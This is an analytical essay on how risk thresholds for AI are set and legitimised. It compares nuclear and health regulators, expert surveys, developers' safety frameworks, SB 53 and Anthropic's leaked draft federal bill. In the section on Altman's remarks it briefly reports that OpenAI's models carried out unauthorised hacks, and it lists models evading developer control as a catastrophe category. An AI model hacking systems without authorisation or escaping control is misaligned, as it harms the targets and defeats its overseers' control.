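HSE put the maximum tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. The first figure was about the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and the second was close to the average person's risk of dying on the roads. HSE proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for people living near a new nuclear station. It regarded any risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. The FDA's one in a million covers a whole lifetime, so HSE's figure allows about seventy times as much risk. When a risk falls between the maximum tolerable and broadly acceptable levels, the operator has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues trace this principle, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"),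 to a 1974 Act of Parliament.

### Did citizens choose any of them?

Citizens didn't choose any of these numbers directly, but they had more say in some than in others.

The FDA's one-in-a-million figure had the weakest claim to legitimacy when it was new. Two cancer researchers had picked a value because their formula needed one, and the FDA adjusted it while deciding how sensitive a laboratory test should be. In 1990, Congress wrote one in a million into the Clean Air Act as a trigger for tighter limits on industrial emissions. Congress could have picked another number, so legislators whom voters could remove had now made the choice, at least for air pollution.

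HSE relied partly on the risks people already put up with, such as driving. That is a sensible place to start, but drivers choose to drive and benefit from the trip. Someone who lives beside a reactor didn't choose the risk and gets the same electricity as someone 200 miles away. HSE seems to have recognized this problem, because it distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. Parliament had chosen the principle that operators must do whatever is reasonably practicable, but HSE chose the numerical risk limits on either side of it.

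The NRC's goals probably come closest to something citizens could have chosen. The two goals it stated in words are aims in Christiano's sense. An ordinary person could understand and object to them, and the NRC asked for objections before it adopted them. But "no significant additional risk" could mean 1 per cent as easily as 0.1 per cent. The commissioners chose the figure, and voters could hold them responsible only through the president who appointed them and the senators who confirmed them.

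Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that many now use one in a million a year for the risk to an individual. Their agreement may mostly reflect this copying rather than shared values. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, British limits on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels set the threshold at 1 in a billion. Some of the difference must come from the activities themselves, but engineering is unlikely to explain a 100,000-fold gap.

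Anyone who can do the arithmetic can at least find the value judgement in the Dutch nuclear limit and disagree with it. The limit allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, it allows 1 in a billion, which is 10,000 times lower. A chance only a hundred times lower would keep expected deaths the same, so the rule in effect treats each death in the larger accident as a hundred times as bad. The imaginary AI panel that banned a model to prevent mass attacks applied a similar weight of sixty, but nobody could have seen that by reading its rule.

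### A risk threshold for AI

Koessler and colleagues would like AI to have numerical risk limits like these too, but they don't want every decision to rest on them. Most industries compare an estimated risk directly with the limit. Because risk estimates for AI are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would mainly use the limit to help set capability thresholds. The NRC similarly uses its safety goals to judge whether existing plants need new requirements.

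Under their proposal, the risk threshold would inform a capability threshold but not determine it. If a company's estimates suggested that a capability threshold allowed more risk than its risk threshold, the company could still keep the capability threshold if the capability were very beneficial or if it had good reasons to distrust the estimates. Exceeding a risk threshold could also trigger a duty to tell the board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

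Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalise excessive risk later. Once a company has spent heavily on training a model, its managers will want to believe that the model's risk is acceptable. If they can't change the limit, they have a reason to lower their estimate of the risk instead. Koessler and colleagues admit this, and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. A company could also ask different people to estimate each step of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

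Someone also has to decide what the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues describe an example rule that counts only direct effects, so it includes harm to users and harm by malicious actors but leaves out harm to workers whom AI displaces. The number of separate limits also matters. American rocket launch regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. An AI developer with separate limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would likewise be accepting the sum of all three risks, which someone who read only one of the limits could easily miss.

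Benefits are even harder to measure. To work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, maritime regulators took a ratio from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. The same method would count an AI company's subscription revenue but could miss most of the value of a scientific discovery made with its model.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable because the harm from a dangerous model would fall largely on outsiders. A company has weak incentives to protect people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, and no authority to decide for them. Regulators also know things that developers don't, such as how many groups are trying to obtain a biological weapon.

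This is a good argument against letting companies decide, but it doesn't ensure that citizens decide. The NRC and HSE were regulators too, and their staff and appointees still picked the figures. Koessler and colleagues say that public consultation can be part of setting a limit. They also point out that a number is only one way to decide when a risk is acceptable. A regulator could instead require the best available technology, or the consent of the people exposed. Requiring consent puts individual rights first, while capping the likelihood of harm leans towards general welfare. Koessler and colleagues observe that people who choose between such criteria rarely state the ethical view behind them.

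### Whom experts would ask

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts on who should set thresholds for AI. They invited 379 people, mostly from a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Among participants who gave their sector, academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for about a fifth to a quarter. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

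| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| AI companies should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set them | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should give input | 1.43 |
| Civil society should give input | 1.28 |
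| Intergovernmental organisations should give input | 1.19 |
| AI companies should give input | 1.12 |
| The people most affected should give input | 1.04 |
| The public should give input | 0.66 |

The experts disagreed with the first statement more than with any other in the survey, although it describes fairly well how most AI thresholds came about. They also rejected the common defence that companies should set thresholds until governments are ready. Concern about conflicts of interest received the second-highest agreement of all 98 statements (1.54), and the experts worried that companies would play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

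The experts wanted to hear from the public, but less than from anyone else on the list. Some cited the lay competence objection, that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to give meaningful input. This objection is reasonable for capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do in a laboratory, but much weaker for risk thresholds. The question about input covered both kinds together, so the experts might have rated the public higher if they had considered risk thresholds separately.

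The answers to another question, about risk thresholds, are less reassuring. The experts mildly agreed that thresholds should rest on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks that people accept in everyday life (−0.02). The road comparison shows good reasons to doubt that method, but it was the only option that drew on ordinary people's attitudes.

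Respondents in the private sector were also less keen on Koessler and colleagues' main proposal, that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds. They were neutral (−0.08), while other respondents tended to agree (0.70). Only about 25 respondents were from the private sector, so the exact figures don't mean much.

The researchers tried to include the public through an open consultation on the OECD's AI website. It attracted 45 people, who had to log in and write answers to six open questions. They recommended 79 publications, most often Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds. Three respondents had also taken part in the expert survey. The respondents were not typical members of the public, and more of them mentioned expert assessment (12) than public consultation (8) as a way to set thresholds.

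The survey also framed the options for its respondents. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, and so may have implied that they were. Jonas Schuett, the lead author, had also co-written the proposal for risk thresholds. The results are good evidence that experts distrust companies acting alone, but weaker evidence that they want numerical thresholds.

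### From Seoul to the European code

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies said they would set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They said they would do this with input from trusted actors, including their own governments where appropriate. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to identify their own thresholds, at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards.

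*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counted twelve companies with a framework and six, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had promised one but did not have one. Governments had planned to continue their work on thresholds at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the closing statement contained none, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. In August 2025, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

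Governments' AI thresholds mostly measure computing power. EU law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and a US order used 10²⁶ until the next administration rescinded it. These figures help officials identify which models to examine but don't set a limit on acceptable harm. The experts in the survey broadly agreed that nobody should use computing power alone to judge whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). In 2025, California passed a law that makes large developers publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. At the end of September 2026, AI executives went to the White House to sign an agreement on voluntary standards, while Congress had still not passed an AI law.

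The EU came closest to asking for a number in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties. Providers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. The code names four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one, the provider then has to take several steps:

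1. It defines acceptance criteria, normally as tiers of capability, including at least one tier that its model has not reached.
2. It explains why the criteria are appropriate and how it will use them, with a safety margin.
3. It applies the criteria to its model and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
4. It gives its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

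European officials decided which dangers count but let each provider decide how much of each is acceptable. The code sets no maximum number of deaths or probability of harm. In principle, one provider could accept a hundred times as much pandemic risk as another, and both could comply if they justified their criteria.

There is a reasonable case for this. When the code was drafted, nobody could have defended a single figure for every model, and companies have to justify their criteria to an official rather than just announce them. The AI Office can also compare companies' criteria and learn which are too lax. But citizens will find it harder to take part, because a signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only where that is necessary for dealing with the risks.

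### What developers have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first released by the non-profit SaferAI in December 2025 and later revised, scores twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. Three of the criteria cover whether a company had said how much risk it would tolerate and whom it had asked.

| Developer | Describes a tolerable risk, at least in words | Adds a probability | Consults the public or seeks regulators' guidance |
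|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Only Google DeepMind scored above zero in the last column, for referring to research and to information that companies share in industry forums. So the raters found no sign in the twelve documents that any company had asked the public how much risk to accept.

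Meta did best in the first column because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent for each danger, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI and OpenAI give very different figures for severity. xAI's policy refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people and cost $5 billion would be well over xAI's threshold but under OpenAI's. Neither company says how likely such an event would have to be before it stopped. The raters' example of a complete answer is less than a 1 per cent chance a year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

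Google DeepMind says that its thresholds for the danger that a model might pursue its own goals are exploratory, and that it does not attach "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them. That statement earned it no credit, but it is more informative than calling a risk "severe" or "meaningful" without explaining what that means.

These scores have limits. The raters looked only at the frameworks, so a company that consulted people but didn't write it down would get a zero. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company replaced its commitment to pause. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. The raters deliberately used a high standard, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop one, though a company doesn't need decades of experience to ask the public a question.

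### "Some bad things happening"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described his own view of the trade-off more plainly than his company's framework does. In October 2026, he was asked on a Politico podcast how he and OpenAI differed from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on new rules for AI. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he answered that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people's agency.

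Altman's point was more limited than the remark suggests, though it could easily sound callous after a summer in which OpenAI's models had carried out more than one unauthorised hack. He said that nobody could prevent every misuse, and that he would not accept severe restrictions on access even if they guaranteed no major hacks and no scams, because people would do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He excluded catastrophic risks and said society should accept bounded risks that it understands. OpenAI had also supported California's law and asked for it to go further.

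Any limit above zero accepts some harm, and the NRC and HSE accepted some deaths when they set theirs. It is useful for a developer to say so in public. But Altman's answer combines a forecast of how much good and bad people will do with AI, which experts can debate, with a judgment about whether a large benefit to many people justifies ruinous fraud against a few. That judgment is about ends, and a person who loses her savings to an AI scam may not be one of the people who gain. Altman was entitled to give his opinion on it, but he has no special authority to make that judgment for "the world".

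He also didn't say where bounded risks stop and catastrophic ones start. If he was using the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's framework, a hack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would count as bounded. Many people who agree with his general principle might not accept that classification.

The choice Altman described resembles the ballot that offered voters only 10 or 0. Very few people would give up most of AI's benefits to prevent every scam, so nearly everyone would choose to accept some bad things. Altman called for a middle ground, but that could mean many different positions. Amodei has proposed one of them, a regulator like the US aviation authority that could require tests and block or reverse a model's release. Someone could accept some bad things and still want that regulator.

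### Is an honest number possible?

Developers could reasonably reply that they can't honestly state a tolerable risk when nobody can estimate the risk of any particular model, and that a figure would look scientific but mean almost nothing.

Koessler and colleagues are right that risk estimates are unreliable. They point out that there have been few incidents to learn from, that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and that companies and governments each hold information the other lacks. Suppose five assessors each estimate one step of a biological attack, and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The combined estimate could then be wrong by a factor of 243, so a true risk of 1 in 10,000 could come out as 1 in 41 or as 1 in 2.4 million. A company that wanted to pass could easily find a defensible assumption that let it. The experts in the survey agreed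 that reliable methods are lacking (1.23), and on average they were neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00).

But this is an objection to relying on an estimate, not to setting a limit. A town can set a speed limit near a school before its police own a radar gun. In the same way, people can decide that a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass attack is too high without knowing whether any model exceeds it. The NRC was in a similar position in 1986. It knew that estimates of reactor accidents were very uncertain, so it treated its numbers as goals and kept its detailed engineering rules.

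A company that leaves the number out still has to choose how much risk to accept. Suppose its assessors estimate that a new model adds between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a mass attack. The directors decide such a wide range is useless and release the model. They are either accepting a risk of 1 in 500 or betting other people's lives that the highest estimate is wrong. If they hold the model back, they have decided that the benefits aren't worth that bet. Koessler and colleagues likewise say that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they develop or deploy a model.

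A company can also raise its risk limit more easily if it has never stated it. If it accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk this year and a 1 in 1,000 risk next year, outsiders can object to the change only if the company has disclosed both figures. Otherwise, they have to guess from the long technical report with each release whether the models became safer or the company accepted more risk.

A stated number can also do harm, because the public might take "no more than 1 in 10,000" as a verified guarantee when it is only the product of several guesses. A company could reduce that danger by publishing the range of estimates beside the limit and saying which end of the range it uses. It could also start with the questions that need no forecast, such as how much worse 1,000 deaths in one attack are than 1,000 separate deaths, whether a lost job counts as harm, and which way to err when its assessors disagree.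 The company has no reason to delay asking the public these questions, because better estimates won't answer them.

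## What happens when developers' thresholds are proposed as law?

A company can leave its risk limit vague, but legislators find that harder because a law must define whom it covers and when officials may act. They need numerical thresholds, and the first ones for AI came with very little explanation. In 2026, a developer proposed its own thresholds to Congress.

### Counting computation

The earliest AI thresholds in law were based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act, in 2021, had no such threshold. Negotiators added one, at 10²⁵ operations, in the final talks of December 2023. The Act's recitals justify using compute on the grounds that it roughly tracks what a model can do, but give no reason for setting the threshold at 10²⁵ rather than ten times higher. The Commission said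 at the time that the threshold covered the most advanced models then available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood such models well enough.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Developers of models above that threshold had to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. The order gives no reason for the number, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, which makes sense if one is willing to accept many more false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous biology model. The order no longer applies, but California used 10²⁶ again in a 2025 law.

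Fixed compute thresholds get laxer with time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched next year by one that California's law doesn't cover. In three years, a model with the same abilities would need about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the European threshold too. The Commission can change its figure without a new law. If it doesn't, it lets increasingly capable models avoid the extra scrutiny.

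Compute thresholds also determine which companies the rules apply to. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would cover models above 10²⁵ operations. According to Chen (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an analysis for a Chinese business outlet, the rules would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Chen counts five companies that qualify (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) and argues that the rules would suit them and make entry very expensive for newcomers. That seems overstated, since the rules would not apply to a newcomer until it was already large. I worry more that a small company with an equally dangerous model would be exempt.

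### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, says how bad a catastrophe has to be. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of these causes:

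- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. New York's legislators passed a bill in June 2025 with thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. The bills addressed much the same dangers, so their thresholds probably differ more because of bargaining than because of evidence. The findings at the start of SB 53 give California's reasons for wanting more openness from developers, but no reason for setting the threshold at 50 people. The law requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of the models and companies it covers,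 but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

The definition's casualty and damage thresholds are oddly matched. If 50 casualties are as serious as $1 billion in damage, each casualty counts for $20 million, about twice the value US policymakers usually assign to a life. The definition also doesn't add the two kinds of harm together, so a cyberattack that killed 40 people and did $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold, even though the total loss would be $1.3 billion at $10 million a life. Legislators may have just wanted round numbers, which is fine, but the numbers they choose still determine which harms meet the definition.

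The companies clearly influenced the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. But California's threshold is far stricter than the one in OpenAI's framework, so legislators seem to have adopted the companies' procedures but not their idea of a severe harm.

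Under SB 53, the definition determines which dangers a large developer has to assess and report on. It doesn't allow California to stop a model. If the threshold is too low, the main downside is extra paperwork for developers.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft used the same figures to decide when the government may block a model, a much more serious purpose.

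Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the conditions, all of which must hold at once. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It must come from a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control, or a cyberattack.

"Imminent" may be the hardest requirement in the draft to meet. Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of anyone planning to make one. The harm is foreseeable, but a company's lawyer could argue that it isn't imminent until someone starts planning an attack, and by then the model might have been on sale for months. A judge could read the word more broadly and treat the release itself as the start of the danger. California's definition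 avoids the problem by requiring a "material" risk instead.

The procedure has several steps:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, assesses the model. The developer may pay for this as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to report it to the department.
3. The department petitions the federal district court in Washington, DC, and makes its own case that the model is dangerous.
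4. A judge decides whether to block the model.

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

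The judge would have to consider that harm to some extent, because the department must prove that it passes the threshold, but the text doesn't say that its size matters beyond that. A risk to 60 people and a risk to 60 million would both satisfy the condition, and the text then directs the judge to what the order would cost. Judges normally weigh harms on both sides before granting an injunction, so one might do so here anyway, but whoever drafts the list of factors still decides part of the trade-off.

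Under the draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model. It would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the 50-person threshold or the word "imminent" turned out to be a mistake, only Congress could correct it.

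This was still a move towards regulation for Anthropic. In 2024 it had asked California to remove enforcement before harm occurs from SB 1047 and instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. The LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* quotes the letter making this request.

### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Critics could compare the draft with a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the months of negotiation behind an earlier version. Obernolte wanted a bill that overrode state AI laws and struggled to find a Democrat who would sign it. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support it.

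The table follows Hashim's comparison.

| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation for catastrophic risk | Required | Required |
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators certify themselves | Evaluators must meet standards and hold a licence |
| State laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden |
| State child safety laws | Kept | Kept |
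| Suspension of a model by state legislatures or courts over catastrophic risk | Barred | Not barred |
| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

Hashim considers the Anthropic draft much weaker overall, mainly because it makes a dangerous model so hard to block and leaves evaluators unsupervised. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had anticipated this problem in its June framework, which proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient one, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reported. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten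 over $1 billion* (2026), but the draft departs from the framework at least on evaluators.

### The company's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days after the leak. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's statement at length and disputes most of it.

Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out things Anthropic would like to see in law. He said Congress should override state laws only narrowly, and only in return for a very strong federal standard. But some members wouldn't vote for a bill that left the states free to regulate, he said, so Anthropic had to offer something. Mowshowitz replied that the draft wasn't a very strong standard, and that a text offered as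 a template anchors all later negotiations.

Cimino wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act against dangerous workplaces, but with safeguards against abuse of that substantial power. Anthropic had reason to fear abuse because it had been fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk. Mowshowitz also takes that fear seriously, but he points out that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has been notified. He wants the same for AI, so that a court could order a model taken down first and hear arguments soon after, because some AI mistakes may be impossible to undo.

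In a made-up example, the department brings 100 cases, and 10 of the models are dangerous. A court that is strict with the department blocks four of the dangerous models and one harmless one. A lenient court blocks nine dangerous models and 30 harmless ones. Lawyers can help estimate these numbers, but they have no special insight into whether stopping five more dangerous models is worth delaying 29 more harmless ones. A company that expects its model to be among the 29 has a stake in the answer, even if its argument about abuse is sound.

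Cimino defended the threshold by saying that Anthropic had taken it directly from California law. The figures do come from that law, but they serve a different purpose there. A legislature might require developers to report on dangers of that size, yet want officials to intervene long before a danger grew that large. Chen notes that no publicly known AI safety incident, including that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, would have met the draft's conditions. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

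### Did the row open up the choice?

Cimino responded to the criticism within four days, saying the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promising to revise it. The revision would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader outline for legislation, with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The October draft had left out pacing because, Cimino said, Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn such new ideas into law. On 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned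 AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that his team had gone beyond its task, that the language on state laws was too broad, and that he hadn't read the text himself. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed and that he would join the lobbying in person.

This episode is good evidence that outsiders can challenge a developer's framing once they can see it. They had the full text, a rival bill to compare it with, and several specialists who could explain that same weekend what "without deference" would mean in court. The episode is weaker evidence that the system exposes such framing on its own, since Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few offices and the public learned of it from a leak. Congress would have published any resulting bill before voting on it, so critics would eventually have seen the wording, but they might not have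 known who wrote it.

The critics mostly argued for making catastrophes easier to prevent, and the FRONTIER Act helped them because it has the same purpose. Chen was unusual in pointing out that job losses, deepfakes and discriminatory algorithms can't trigger a block. Amodei gives widespread job losses as a reason for federal action, but Anthropic put its answer to them in a separate economic framework, with proposals such as wage insurance and a larger safety net. These would compensate people who lose their jobs, rather than delay a model so that people could keep them.

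Neither bill offers delay, which some people would prefer to compensation, though compensation may well be the better policy. Nor does either bill offer a federal law on top of strong state laws. As in the setter model, competition between two proposers does little for people whose goals neither proposer shares. The dispute therefore opened the existing clauses to debate far more than it added new options.

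In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a more basic objection in September, before the leak. He doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### An industry standards authority

The industry was already planning to do so. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had called in July for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He thought industry would have to provide most of the money, because testing on this scale needs expensive staff and computers.

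The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported later that month that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority would reportedly certify outside auditors and set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, but nobody has said how it would enforce those standards.

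The proposed AI authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules for public comment and can reject them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Without a supervising agency or compulsory membership, the AI authority would have FINRA's expertise, but elected governments would have no agency through which to overrule it, and companies could leave.

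There are still good arguments for giving this work to a private body. Engineers at AI companies know how to test their models, a private body can rewrite a test in weeks, and shared rules could reduce the pressure to cut corners. Much of the body's work would be technical, such as making sure that two laboratories running the same test get the same result. But the score a model needs before release determines how much danger everyone else has to live with, so setting it is not a purely technical decision.

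Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he objected to who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, not to guardrails themselves. Gomez has commercial interests of his own, but his complaint has some force when considered alongside Anthropic's October draft. If Congress had passed that draft, the Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators, and an authority run by the largest developers might have set them instead.

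### Europe's standards committees

EU law gives private bodies a similar task. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to the European standards organisations. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The Act requires that the risks remaining after a provider has taken precautions be acceptable, but it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Before the Act was adopted, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* that such judgements depend on values and context, and that they need civic legitimacy, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. A technical committee has trouble supplying either the guidance or the input. Large companies can send teams of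 experts to its meetings, while academics and civil society groups often struggle to find the time and money to attend. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, warns that relying on standards in this way risks too much private governance and too little democratic oversight.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe three ways a standards body could handle questions like this. A recruitment tool might, for example, wrongly reject 3 per cent of qualified men and 5 per cent of qualified women. The body could decide for itself how large a gap is fair, but nobody elected it to make that moral choice. It could look for an existing consensus, as such bodies have tended to do, but if there isn't one, it will write something vague and leave the decision to the developer. Or it could require the developer to test the tool and publish both error rates, and let the people with a legitimate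 say decide what gap is fair.

Laux and colleagues prefer the last of these, "ethical disclosure by default". It would leave the committee with work that suits it, and an employer or works council could reject a tool even if it met every technical requirement. The committee would still have to choose which error rates developers report, so the problem of risk measures would remain. Local decisions work better for some dangers than for others. A firm can decide which recruitment software to use on its own applicants, but it can't accept a pandemic risk on behalf of people in the next town. For dangers like that, the EU's code for the most capable models currently lets each developer propose its own acceptance criteria.

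## What have citizens been asked about AI, and who wrote the questions?

Developers, universities and governments have asked thousands of people what they want from AI. Each time, someone chose the subject beforehand, and sometimes the possible answers. Those choices can affect whether participants get to choose goals or only adjust the details of a plan the organisers have already settled on. Five exercises between 2023 and 2026 differed widely in how much they let participants decide.

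### Rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles for how they should behave. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited roughly 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). They wanted to see how a list chosen by the public would differ from the company's own, and how a model trained on it would behave.

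In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report that the sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. But the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements. Participants voted on statements and could add their own after 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

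Huang and colleagues think their 21 statements probably made little difference, since mainly the first few voters would have seen them. Still, at least nine of the 21 appear almost word for word among the 75 principles in the final constitution. These are mostly things few people would oppose, such as not endorsing torture, so participants might well have suggested them anyway. Of the eight statements the organisers had marked as potentially controversial, only the one about conspiracy theories has a close counterpart in the constitution.

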